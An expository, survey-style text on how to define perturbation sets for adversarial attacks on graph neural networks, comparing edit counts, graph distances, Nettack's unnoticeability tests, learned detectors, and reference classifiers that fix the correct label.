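Without that symmetry, an ordinary certificate can be valid but nearly worthless. For example, a model that ignores the graph and always returns biology for row 1 and physics for the other rows has a valid ordinary certificate for every budget, because its output never changes. After the swap, it still returns biology for row 1, which now holds a physics paper, so it fails the definition without any edits.

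A certification method can also break the symmetry. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and returns each node's most frequent class, and the certificate holds for this smoothed model. If the noise deleted more edges at low-numbered nodes, for example, the smoothed model could depend on the numbering even if the original model did not. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that a common form of noise for sparse graphs, which adds and deletes edges at separate rates, preserves the symmetry.

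They also extended existing certificates to edit distances in which additions and deletions have different costs. For a two-layer graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, raising the cost of adding an edge made many more predictions provably robust at the same budget, while raising the cost of deleting one had almost no effect. They take this as evidence that adding edges is the more effective attack. The noise in that experiment deleted each edge with probability 0.8 and added each missing one with probability 0.001, which may explain part of the asymmetry. But they found a similar pattern for attributes with a certificate that uses no noise.

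### A bridge and an edge in a dense group

Renumbering removes one defect of the edge count, but every edit still has the same weight. For example, suppose two groups of five nodes are joined by a single bridge, and every pair within each group is linked. Deleting any one link gives an edit distance of 1, but deleting the bridge cuts the graph in two, while deleting a link between two nodes away from the bridge leaves their group almost as tightly connected as before.

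Grohe discusses another distance, based on the largest difference between two graphs in the number of edges connecting any two sets of nodes. He argues that it often fits intuition better, since two large random graphs look alike in most global respects but are many edits apart. However, it also gives the same value in both cases when a single edge is deleted.

*DELTACON* (Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos, 2013) tested similarity measures on graphs of this shape. Some of these measures compare the eigenvalues of a matrix, which don't depend on how the nodes are numbered. With the Laplacian $L=D-A$, a common choice in which $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal, removing a link inside a group counted as a larger change than removing the bridge. Two other matrices gave the opposite ranking on that graph, but all three counted removing the bridge as the smaller change when the graph was a dense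 group with a tail.

Koutra and colleagues' measure scores each pair of nodes by how many short routes connect them, then compares the scores before and after the change. Losing the bridge removes every route between the groups, which affects all 25 pairs across the divide, so the measure ranked the bridge higher throughout. However, it assumes we already know which node in one graph corresponds to which node in the other, as we do when accounts have fixed identifiers.

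### Tree and transport distances

A distance could also follow what a GNN is able to distinguish. Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, build theirs from computation trees. The tree of a node starts with the node itself, attaches its neighbours, then attaches the neighbours of those, and so on, which mirrors how a GNN gathers information. The distance between two trees $T_a$ and $T_b$ with root features $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

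$$\text{TD}(T_a,T_b)=\|x_a-x_b\|+w\cdot\text{OT}(\text{subtrees of }a,\ \text{subtrees of }b)$$

OT stands for optimal transport, which matches the subtrees on one side with those on the other so that the total distance, again measured by the tree distance, is as small as possible. The weight $w$ may vary with depth. If one side has fewer subtrees, blank ones with zero features fill the gaps. The Tree Mover's Distance is the smallest total distance when all the trees in one graph are matched with all those in the other, so the numbering of the nodes has no effect.

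Polynomial-time methods can compute this distance exactly. Chuang and Jegelka needed about 32 seconds per pair on graphs averaging 284 nodes. Graphs of that size are far too large for exact edit distances, but 32 seconds is still slow for an attack that compares thousands of candidates. Some different graphs are also at distance zero. A six-node ring and two separate triangles are four edits apart, but if all features are equal, every node has the same computation tree, so the distance between the two graphs is zero. An ordinary GNN cannot distinguish them either.

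For a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, Chuang and Jegelka prove that

$$|h(G)-h(G')|\le \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L+1}K^{(l)}\Big)\cdot\text{TMD}^{L+1}(G,G')$$

where $h$ is the model's output for a whole graph, $L$ is the number of layers and $K^{(l)}$ is the most that step $l$ can stretch a difference. The theorem covers one output per graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, so it gives no direct guarantee for a single node.

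Suppose the nodes of one group have the feature $+1$ and those of the other $-1$, the trees have depth three, and all weights are 1. Deleting an edge between nodes of degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$ then gives a distance of exactly $2(d_u+d_v)$, which is 20 for the bridge and 16 for the edge inside a group. The bridge's distance is larger only because each of its ends has one more link. Deleting a bridge between two nodes of degree two would give a distance of 8, even if it separated much larger communities.

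The Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance, another transport distance, compares the nodes' vectors after repeated averaging over neighbours. After one round of averaging, deleting the inside edge changes no vectors, because every node involved was averaging identical values, while deleting the bridge changes the vectors at both its ends. A GIN adds up its inputs, so losing a neighbour would change the sums in both cases. Accordingly, in Chuang and Jegelka's experiments with GINs on small molecules, the Tree Mover's Distance followed changes in the output closely, and the Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance hardly did.

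Gromov–Wasserstein-type distances let a node match partly with one node and partly with another. Schuchardt and colleagues describe this soft matching as a way to relax the hard search over renumberings, but one that gives weaker guarantees.

### How far embeddings move on average

An embedding is the vector that a model computes for a node. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, ask how far embeddings move when the edges change and the node features are random. They start with a graph filter, a matrix $g$ that turns one number per node, collected in a vector $x$, into $gx$. If $E$ is the difference between the filters of the original and the altered graph, the expected squared movement is

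$$\mathbb E\,\|Ex\|^2=\langle \mathbf K,\,E^\top E\rangle,\qquad \mathbf K=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up the products. The entry $\mathbf K_{uv}$ is positive if $u$ and $v$ tend to have values of the same sign.

If the filter is $A$, each node adds up its neighbours' values, so deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ removes $x_v$ from $u$'s sum and $x_u$ from $v$'s. The formula then gives an expected movement of $\mathbf K_{uu}+\mathbf K_{vv}$, whether or not the two nodes resemble each other. If the filter is the Laplacian, each node adds up its differences from its neighbours, so the expected movement is $2\,\mathbb E[(x_u-x_v)^2]$, which is large when the two nodes differ.

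Suppose each node's value has an average square of 1, and $\mathbf K_{uv}$ is 0.5 within a group and $-0.5$ across groups. The next table, which includes the normalised filter $\hat A$ from Kipf and Welling's model, applies the formula to the two deletions. Each row has its own scale, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Bridge deleted | Inside edge deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Graph edit distance | 1 | 1 |
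| Tree Mover's Distance, depth three | 20 | 16 |
| Expected movement, filter $A$ | 2 | 2 |
| Expected movement, Laplacian | 6 | 2 |
| Expected movement, filter $\hat A$ | 0.105 | 0.055 |

How much more the bridge matters therefore depends on the filter, even with the graph and the features held fixed.

Edits that share a node can also reinforce each other, and counting edges does not capture this. Under the filter $A$, deleting a link from $u$ to its own group and adding a link from $u$ to the other group both shift the sum at $u$ in the same direction. With the values above, the expected movement is 5, compared with 4 for two edits that share no node. Zhang and colleagues use this effect to explain why an older attack, which deletes links within communities and adds links between them, works well.

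The formula is exact only for filters. For models with several layers, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound, and their attack's advantage over simpler attacks shrinks in deeper layers. The result is also an average, whereas a certificate must cover the worst case. Like Koutra and colleagues, they take the matching between nodes as given, but they note that one could insert the best renumbering into $E$.

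### Distance and the correct label

A large change in embeddings doesn't always cause errors. In a graph with homophily, the bridge is the only link that brings the nodes at its ends information from the wrong class. With plain averaging, each of these nodes averages six vectors, five of them from its own group, and deleting the bridge leaves only those five. Most of the measures in the table rank deleting the bridge as the larger change, even though it makes the correct class easier to predict.

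Zhang and colleagues' experiments show a similar mismatch between how far embeddings move and how much accuracy falls. They edited 5% of the edges in test graphs from MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, and measured the accuracy of a simplified GIN. Random edits moved the embeddings by about 29 and lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 70.5%. An attack designed to maximise the movement shifted them by about 96 but lowered accuracy only to 76.6%. These figures vary widely between trained models, and the same attack did the most damage in the other eight pairings of data and model. Movement is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to lost accuracy.

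Distances can also correlate with labels. Chuang and Jegelka classified the molecules in MUTAG with a simple method that used only Tree Mover's Distances, and reached 92.2% accuracy, against 89.4% for a GIN. Nearby molecules in MUTAG often share a label, but this doesn't guarantee that every small change preserves the label. Grohe describes three similar-looking molecules, two of which are closer in the properties that matter for designing fuels, and concludes that no single measure suits all or even most applications.

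The definition by Schuchardt and colleagues has the same limitation. Symmetry determines how the correct classes move when someone renumbers the nodes, but not how they change when someone edits a citation. With $\delta=0$, a model must keep its prediction for every graph within the budget, including graphs where the edits changed a paper's correct topic. Finding those graphs requires a reference classifier to stand in for the correct answer before and after the edits.

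## Changes that leave graph statistics intact

Edit counts and graph distances both measure how far an altered graph is from the original. Zügner and colleagues argued that a limit on the number of edits might not be enough, because a difficult target can require many edits and the result should still look realistic. Their attack, Nettack, accepts an edit only if two tests show that certain statistics of the graph stay close to their original values. A change is unnoticeable in this sense if a chosen detector or statistical test does not flag it. Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, still describe Nettack's two tests as hiding its changes from detectors.

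### The degree test

Most nodes in real networks have few links, and a small number have very many. A power law often describes this pattern: the share of nodes with degree $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and a larger exponent $\alpha$ makes high degrees rarer. Nettack's first test checks whether the degrees before and after the attack could come from the same power law. It estimates the exponent as

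$$\alpha_G \approx 1+|D_G|\Big[\sum_{d\in D_G}\log\frac{d}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}$$

where $D_G$ lists the degrees in graph $G$ that are at least $d_{\min}$, and $|D_G|$ is the length of that list. The test repeats the estimate for the altered graph $G'$ and for the two lists merged into one. It then computes a log-likelihood $\ell$ for each list, which measures how well a power law with the estimated exponent fits those degrees. The test statistic compares two separate power laws with a single shared one:

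$$\Lambda(G,G')=2\big[\ell(D_G)+\ell(D_{G'})-\ell(D_{G}\cup D_{G'})\big]$$

Nettack's test statistic $\Lambda$ is zero when the original and edited graphs have identical degree distributions, and it grows as the distributions diverge. Nettack allows an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

That threshold is far stricter than usual. A typical test raises an alarm when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens in only 5% of cases when two large samples come from the same power law. Zügner and colleagues instead chose the value that $\Lambda$ exceeds in 95% of such cases, reasoning that someone looking for tampering would tolerate many false alarms to miss fewer attacks. However, the 95% applies to independent samples. An altered graph shares nearly all its edges with the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and rises slowly.

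To estimate roughly how much change the threshold permits, suppose 2,000 nodes have degrees of at least $d_{\min}$ and the estimated exponent is 2, which makes the sum in the brackets 2,000. If the number of counted nodes stays the same, $\Lambda$ reaches the threshold of 0.004 when that sum has changed by about 4. Adding a link between two nodes with four links each raises the sum by $2\log(5/4)\approx0.45$, so about nine such additions reach the threshold. But deleting a link between two nodes with five links each lowers the sum by the same amount, so an attacker who alternates between additions and deletions can continue until the budget runs out.

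The test depends on the degrees only through this sum and the number of counted nodes. It therefore can't distinguish a graph in which two nodes have degrees 2 and 8 from one in which both have degree 4, if all other degrees match, because $2\times8=4\times4$. It also assumes a power law, which, as *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* points out, does not fit every real graph.

### The word test

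The second test concerns attributes, here the words in each paper. Removing a word is always allowed, since it can't create an unfamiliar combination. To add word $i$ to paper $u$, the attacker needs

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{c_j}>\sigma$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$. The formula gives the probability of arriving at $i$ in a one-step random walk that starts at a random word in the paper and moves to a random word that has appeared with it. Zügner and colleagues set $\sigma$ to half the highest probability that any word could have.

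Suppose a paper contains only "neural", which has appeared with 50 other words, and "results", which has appeared with 1,000. The word "backpropagation" has appeared with both, so its probability is $\tfrac12(1/50+1/1000)=0.0105$. The threshold is half of that, 0.00525. The word "chemical" has appeared only with "results", so its probability is 0.0005 and the test rejects it. Common words such as "results" provide little support for an addition because they appear with so many other words.

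The test changed which words the attack used. The ten words that Nettack altered most often in papers on neural networks included "david" and "efforts" when it ran without the test, though these were absent or almost absent from that class. With the test, the list included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which had already appeared there at least 25 times. Zügner and colleagues rightly regard these changes as more subtle, but the new words are also typical of probabilistic models, another class in the same dataset. A test for plausible words may therefore favour those that move a paper towards a neighbouring topic.

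The two tests kept the graph's statistics in place but did little to stop the attack. Without them, $\Lambda$ kept growing with the number of edits. With both in force, Nettack still succeeded against the simplified model it uses for its search, and about three changes to links and words were enough for a typical target. Zügner and colleagues then retrained a graph convolutional network on the altered graphs, allowing up to two more changes than the target's degree. The share of targets it classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML, from 88% to 2% on Citeseer, and from 93% to 6% on a network of political blogs.

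### Swapping the ends of two edges

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* gives a simple example of how much a graph can change while every node's degree stays the same. It replaces two edges, $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$, with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$, so each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one. This works for any two edges as long as the new ones don't already exist.

For instance, suppose papers 1 and 2 are on biology and papers 3 and 4 are on physics, with links 1–2 and 3–4. The swap replaces these links with 1–4 and 3–2.

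| Paper | Topic | Neighbour before | Neighbour after | Degree before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | 2 (biology) | 4 (physics) | 1 |
| 2 | Biology | 1 (biology) | 3 (physics) | 1 |
| 3 | Physics | 4 (physics) | 2 (biology) | 1 |
| 4 | Physics | 3 (physics) | 1 (biology) | 1 |

The swap replaces two links between papers on the same topic with two links between papers on different topics. The list of degrees stays the same, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero and no threshold would detect the swap.

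In a larger graph, an attacker can repeat this swap, each time pairing a link inside one topic with a link inside another, until papers mostly cite work on other topics, the opposite of homophily. Random swaps would also eventually erase the original structure. In Cora, links between papers on the same topic would become no more common than chance, which is about one in seven if the seven topics have equal shares of the links.

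This example shows that unchanged degrees are no evidence of unchanged meaning. It doesn't mean that Nettack could rewire a whole graph, since each swap takes four edits and Nettack can make only a limited number. Its direct attacks also can't make these swaps, because every edit must touch the target and a swap also edits links between other nodes. The degrees of other nodes therefore have to change, which the degree test could detect.

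### Assortativity and homophily

Later proposals use statistics that depend on who links to whom. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, chose degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Let $M_{ij}$ be the fraction of links that join a node of degree $i$ to one of degree $j$, and let $q_i=\sum_j M_{ij}$. The assortativity coefficient is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link:

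$$r=\frac{\sum_{ij} ij\,(M_{ij}-q_iq_j)}{\sigma_q^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the distribution $q$. Li and colleagues measure an attack by the average of $|r_G-r_{G'}|$ over the targets, divided by $r_G$, and treat a smaller value as less noticeable. As written, the ratio is hard to interpret when $r_G$ is near zero, and it turns negative when $r_G$ does.

An attacker can also evade this measure with an edge swap by choosing the edges carefully. If papers 1 and 3 have the same degree, as do papers 2 and 4, then every $M_{ij}$ stays the same and so does $r$. Such pairs are easy to find because many nodes have only one or two links. Harmless changes can also alter $r$. For example, swapping links among biology papers of different degrees can change it, although every link still joins two biology papers.

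According to *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, the attacks that Li and colleagues tested were very effective but changed assortativity by a few percent at most, and by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed. The change was probably small because a few edits around one node hardly affect a correlation over thousands of links, so it need not mean that the attacks were well hidden.

Chen and colleagues proposed a more local measure in 2022, mainly for attacks that inject new nodes. It compares a node's features with those of its neighbours:

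$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big)$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$ and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. As *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* recounts, injection attacks gave the distribution of $h_u$ a long tail that the original graph lacked, and a limit on the change in $h_u$ removed the tail. Attacks that only added or removed edges hardly changed the distribution. An attacker who edits edges can link a biology paper to physics papers whose wording happens to resemble biology. A large network contains enough of these, and a paper with few citations may need only one or two.

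Injected nodes can also avoid the measure. Kohli and Sikdar gave their injected nodes all-zero feature vectors, which have no defined cosine similarity and add nothing to the sum at their neighbours.

### When the attacker knows the test

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well such measures work against an attacker who tries to evade them. They used the likelihood-ratio test on degrees and three Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, one each for degrees, homophily scores and clustering coefficients. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that link to each other.

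Their attacker used an existing method to propose four times as many new edges as the budget allowed. It then picked edges from these one at a time, always choosing the one that kept the chosen measure lowest. On Cora, this lowered the measures by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy, and for two measures it became slightly more damaging.

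The measures also missed sizeable attacks. Scores stayed near zero until the number of added edges reached between 5% and 12% of the original number, and none of the four tests was significant at the usual 5% level before added edges reached 10%, which is more than 500 links on Cora. For the likelihood-ratio test, this is partly because the threshold of 3.84 is lenient, about a thousand times Nettack's 0.004, so the result doesn't show that Nettack's own rule would have allowed 500 added links.

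As an alternative, Jo and colleagues trained a model to score individual links. Using only the altered graph, it learns to distinguish existing links from random pairs of unlinked nodes. During training, it sets aside the links that look least plausible, since some may come from an attacker. They measured the probability that a genuine link scores better than an attacker's link, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. For one established attack on Cora, the model reached 0.89, compared with 0.55 for a simpler model based on node degrees.

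A detector can score high on this scale and still raise many false alarms, because the score doesn't depend on how rare the attacker's links are. If a defender flagged 5% of Cora's genuine links as suspicious, they would have about 264 false alarms to check, even if the attacker had added only five links.

### Fixed degrees, different neighbours

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that preserves the target's degree exactly and is also designed to evade a learned detector. It works on graphs with several types of nodes and links, such as a film database that connects films to actors and directors. Each step replaces one of the target's links with another of the same type, for example by changing a film's director, so the target keeps the same number of links of every type. The old neighbour loses a link and the new one gains a link, so degrees in the rest of the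 graph are not perfectly preserved.

With up to three replacements per target, the attack made one common model misclassify 84% of the papers, 69% of the authors and 63% of the films that it had previously classified correctly. Random replacements, which also preserve the target's degrees, had success rates 24 to 53 percentage points lower. They still succeeded roughly a third of the time or more, so even random changes to a neighbourhood can do considerable harm when the degree is fixed.

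The attack also trains a classifier to distinguish ordinary neighbourhoods from rewired ones, and favours edits that this classifier labels as ordinary. This extends the original proposal to say that the altered neighbourhood should look like a sample from the same distribution as the clean data on any statistic. The attempt only partly succeeded, since a separately trained detector reduced the attack's success by 18 to 20 percentage points on all three datasets, even though the targets' degrees did not reveal the rewiring. Gao and colleagues count any departure from the original label as a success, and they don't check whether that label still fits the rewired target.

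### Three properties that often get merged

An attack on a graph can make few edits, escape a detector, or preserve the correct class without doing either of the other two. In images, a tight pixel limit usually keeps a change hidden and preserves the correct class. Work on graphs has often treated a small edit budget or a passed detection test as if it did the same.

Suppose an account in a social network belongs to the community that receives most of its links, and the degree test uses 2,000 accounts and an exponent of 2, as in the calculation above.

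| Change | Few edits | Detector | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account's only link moves to a member of the other community who shares none of its interests | Yes, two | A filter on feature similarity flags the new link | Changes |
| Repeated swaps turn thousands of links within communities into links between them | No | The degree test stays at zero | Changes for many accounts |
| An account with four links adds 200 more within its own community, to accounts that also have four | No, 200 | The degree test gives about 0.6, far above 0.004 | Stays the same |

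The answers in the second column depend on which detector is used. A filter on feature similarity might catch many of the swapped links, while the ordinary threshold of 3.84 would not flag the 200 additions. Calling a change unnoticeable is therefore incomplete without naming the detector. The class column also depends on which rule assigns accounts to communities.

### Why detection still matters

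A real adversary does have to avoid detection. If a platform notices a fraudster's fake links and closes the accounts, the attack fails even if the links would have fooled the model. The correct class may also depend on facts outside the graph. A fraudulent account, for example, remains fraudulent however its owner rearranges its links, so the edits can't make the model's new answer right. The attacker is then limited by cost and the risk of getting caught, and the definition of the perturbation set should include a test that represents that risk.

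This defence works best for tests that someone would actually run. Jo and colleagues likewise say that attackers should plan for the measures defenders would realistically use. By that standard, $\Lambda$ is an awkward choice because a defender can't compute it without a trusted copy of the original graph, and a defender who has that copy could just list the edges that differ. A defender could compare this month's graph with last month's, but ordinary growth would add to the difference. A model that scores edges using only the altered graph is closer to a defender's situation.

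The choice of tests also affects how robust a model appears, since each added test shrinks the perturbation set and can raise worst-case accuracy. The higher figure is fair only if the platform runs that test, because otherwise an attacker can use the graphs that the evaluation left out. For Nettack the difference seems small, since the attack worked nearly as well with its tests as without them.

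This defence is harder to apply to citation networks than to fraud. A paper's citations are part of the evidence for its topic, so an edit that no detector flags may still change the paper's correct class.

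## What it means for a change to preserve the correct label

Suppose a biology paper has links to three other biology papers and one physics paper, and someone adds links to three more physics papers. If a model still classifies the paper as biology, it may be right because the new links are misleading, or wrong because they are good evidence that the paper is about physics. Edit counts, graph distances, and the degree and word tests of Zügner and colleagues don't distinguish these cases, because none of them refers to the correct class. To distinguish them, one has to state the correct class before and after the change.

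### A reference classifier

In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed that an attacker may use an altered graph only if a "gold standard" classifier gives the target the same class before and after the change. Citation networks have no such classifier, so there they let the attacker delete only one link, within two steps of the target. They did not allow more deletions because papers have few links on average, and removing two or more might change a paper's true class. On Cora, the most damaging single deletions lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%.

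*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* gives two definitions that both compare the model under test, $f$, with a reference classifier, $g$, whose output is treated as correct on both the original graph $G=(X,A)$ and the altered graph $G'=(X',A')$. Both classifiers may also use known class labels, which the notation here omits.

An altered graph in the perturbation set is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if it meets three conditions:

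1. $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, so the model is right on the original graph.
2. $g(G')_v=g(G)_v$, so the change preserves the correct class.
3. $f(G')_v\neq g(G)_v$, so the model's answer on the altered graph is wrong.

An altered graph is an over-robust example if it meets these conditions instead:

1. $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, so the model is again right on the original graph.
2. $g(G')_v\neq g(G)_v$, so the change alters the correct class.
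3. $f(G')_v=g(G)_v$, so the model keeps its old answer, which is now wrong.

The first condition, which both definitions share, excludes nodes that the model misclassifies before any perturbation. These are ordinary errors, already included in the model's accuracy. For a node that the model classifies correctly, a perturbation has four possible outcomes.

| | $g$ keeps its class | $g$ changes its class |
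|---|---|---|
| $f$ keeps its class | Robust, and correct | Over-robust |
| $f$ changes its class | Adversarial | Correct if $f$ and $g$ pick the same new class |

The definitions also affect how to read a certificate. A proof that $f$ gives the same answer throughout $B(X,A)$ rules out adversarial examples in that set. But if $f$ was right on the original graph and the set contains a graph that $g$ classifies differently from the original, the same proof shows that $f$ is over-robust.

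### A model that never changes its answer

A model that returns "biology" for every node can't have an adversarial example, because that requires a correct answer on the original graph and a different answer on the altered one. Judged by adversarial robustness alone, this model is perfect, although it is wrong half of the time if the graph contains equal numbers of biology and physics papers. Its fault is visible when we also measure over-robustness. For any biology paper, each allowed graph that makes physics the correct class is an over-robust example, because the model still returns "biology".

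If only edges can change, a model that ignores edges gets a perfect robustness score in a conventional test. A model that uses edges well can't match that score if the test includes edits that change the correct class.

Having both kinds of robustness does not guarantee that a model is useful. A two-class model that always returns the opposite of $g$ is never right on the original graph, so the first condition always fails and the model has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* uses this inverted classifier to prove that accuracy must remain a separate requirement.

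### The same problem in images

Both ideas came from work on images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) defined an adversarial change by the same three conditions, with human vision as the reference classifier. They reproduce handwritten digits and small photographs whose true label changed under attacks small by the usual measures. One attack altered 4.5% of the pixels, and another kept the Euclidean length of the change within 6. They argue that such changes should not count as adversarial.

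Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) discussed the image counterpart of over-robustness in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They called it invariance-based adversarial examples, where the meaning of the picture changes but the model's answer stays the same. They relied on people to label the altered pictures and did not introduce a reference classifier.

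Image distances, like counts of graph edits, can fail to show whether a change preserves the correct label. For a node in a large graph, however, researchers usually have to construct the reference for the correct label themselves.

### A graph with a known best answer

One way to construct a reference is to generate the graph by known rules and then calculate the best possible classifier. The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) generates nodes one at a time, in three steps:

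1. Choose one of two classes with a fair coin.
2. Draw the node's features from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. Its mean is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other.
3. Link the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if their classes match and $q$ if they differ.

If $p$ is larger than $q$, the graph has homophily. Repeating the steps once more adds a new node, so the model suits inductive learning.

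*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* uses 1,000 nodes with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, so an average node has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.75 of the other, close to the figures for Cora. The parameter $K$ is the distance between the two class means in units of $\sigma$, so a larger $K$ makes the features more informative. At $K=1$, the best classifier that uses only the features classifies 68.4% of new nodes correctly, and the best one that also uses the graph classifies 91.7% correctly. At $K=5$, the figures are 99.3% and 99.8%, so the links hardly improve accuracy.

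The Bayes classifier serves as $g$. It has the fewest expected errors of any classifier because it always returns the most probable class given its input. For a new node, the input is the features, the links and the classes of all the other nodes.

Call the two classes $s$ and $t$. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, are positive when $s$ is more probable. Both classes are equally likely before anyone looks at the node, so Bayes' rule reduces the log-odds to a comparison of how well each class explains the links and the features:

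$$\ln\frac{P(y_v=s\mid G)}{P(y_v=t\mid G)}=\sum_{u\neq v}\ln\frac{P(A_{vu}\mid y_v=s,\,y_u)}{P(A_{vu}\mid y_v=t,\,y_u)}+\ln\frac{P(X_v\mid y_v=s)}{P(X_v\mid y_v=t)}$$

Each other node $u$ contributes one of four amounts to the sum.

| Class of $u$ | Linked to $v$ | Not linked to $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $\ln(p/q)=+1.435$ | $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}=-0.005$ |
| $t$ | $\ln(q/p)=-1.435$ | $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=+0.005$ |

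A missing link is very weak evidence, but every node has nearly a thousand of them. If the two classes are equally large, these small amounts almost cancel. What remains raises the value of each link from 1.435 to 1.440, a correction small enough to ignore here. If $v$ has $k_s$ neighbours in class $s$ and $k_t$ in class $t$, the log-odds are then

$$\ln\frac{P(y_v=s\mid G)}{P(y_v=t\mid G)}\approx(k_s-k_t)\ln\frac pq+\frac{2\,\mu^\top X_v}{\sigma^2}$$

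where $\mu$ is the mean for class $s$. Among nodes of class $s$, the feature term has an average of $K^2/2$, which is 0.5 at $K=1$ and 12.5 at $K=5$.

### How many links change the answer

Suppose the biology paper with four links is a node of this kind, linked to three biology papers and one physics paper. Its links contribute $(3-1)\times1.435=2.87$ to the log-odds in favour of biology. If the feature term has its average value, the log-odds start at 3.37 for $K=1$ and 15.37 for $K=5$. Each added link to a physics paper lowers them by 1.435.

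| Links added to physics papers | Log-odds at $K=1$ | Log-odds at $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.37 | 15.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 12.50 |
| 3 | −0.94 | 11.07 |
| 10 | −10.98 | 1.02 |
| 11 | −12.42 | −0.42 |

Physics becomes the more probable class after three added links if the features are weak, but only after eleven if they are strong. Adding three links is therefore the same number of edits in both graphs, but it changes the correct class only in the graph with weak features.

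These thresholds vary between nodes because the feature term varies. At $K=1$, nearly a third of nodes have features that point to the wrong class, and two or fewer added links would be enough to reach their thresholds.

Deleting a link to a biology paper lowers the log-odds by the same 1.435 as adding a link to a physics paper. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* proves that no other link edits change the Bayes answer in fewer steps. Attacks on models mostly make the same edits. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020) reports that 83% to 91% of Nettack's link changes on three citation networks were additions, and that at least 98.5% of the added links joined papers of different classes. The same kind of edit can therefore fool a model or change the most probable class, and an attack's success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

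### Three meanings of a correct label

"Correct label" has at least three meanings. It can be the most probable class given the graph, a fixed fact about the node that holds whatever links the node has, or a function of the graph that anyone with the whole graph could in principle compute. An edit may preserve the label in one of these senses and change it in another.

Suppose the three new links in the example are false citations that someone inserted into a database. The paper's actual topic is still biology, because its text has not changed. But if the correct label means the most probable class given the graph, it is now physics if the features are weak. The graph would determine the paper's actual topic only under a rule that defines topics by links, such as one that assigns each paper the topic most of its neighbours share.

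A fraudster's account is a clearer case of a fixed fact, since new links never make it legitimate. Dai and colleagues describe a criminal who connects with others on a social network to disguise himself from a model that predicts credit risk. These connections may well make "legitimate" the most probable class given the graph, as he intends.

A molecule's graph can describe the whole object to be classified. Deleting the bond between carbon and oxygen in ethanol leaves two fragments, neither of which is ethanol, so there is no reason to expect them to have ethanol's toxicity. The label is then close to a function of the graph, although nobody has an exact formula for it and a laboratory test would have to serve as the reference classifier. But if the bond is missing only because someone mistyped a database entry, the substance and its toxicity haven't changed. The altered adjacency matrix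 is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the matrix alone whether the label has changed.

The number of connected components, the separate pieces that make up a graph, depends only on the graph. In the path $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, adding the link $a$–$d$ leaves one component, while deleting $b$–$c$ instead would make two. Dai and colleagues trained a GNN to distinguish random graphs with one, two or three components. Their gold-standard classifier counts the components exactly by traversing the graph once, so the attacker could reject any edit that changed the count. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, one attack still lowered the accuracy of a five-step model from 97.9% to 42.5%. The correct answer had provably stayed the same, so all the added errors were genuine.

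A label of this kind can also survive very large changes. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, call a set of perturbations sound if one can prove the correct answer for every altered instance. One of their problems is satisfiability: whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An example is

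$$(v_1\lor v_2\lor\neg v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". A GNN can read this formula as a graph with a node for each bracket, a node for each variable and each negated variable, and five links that record which terms appear in which bracket. Setting $v_1$ to true satisfies both brackets. One can therefore delete the other three links, 60% of the total, and know that the formula is still satisfiable.

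By contrast, the formula $(v_1)\land(\neg v_1\lor v_2)$ has three links, and deleting only the link for $v_2$ makes it impossible to satisfy. So the share of links an attacker changes is a poor guide to whether the answer changes.

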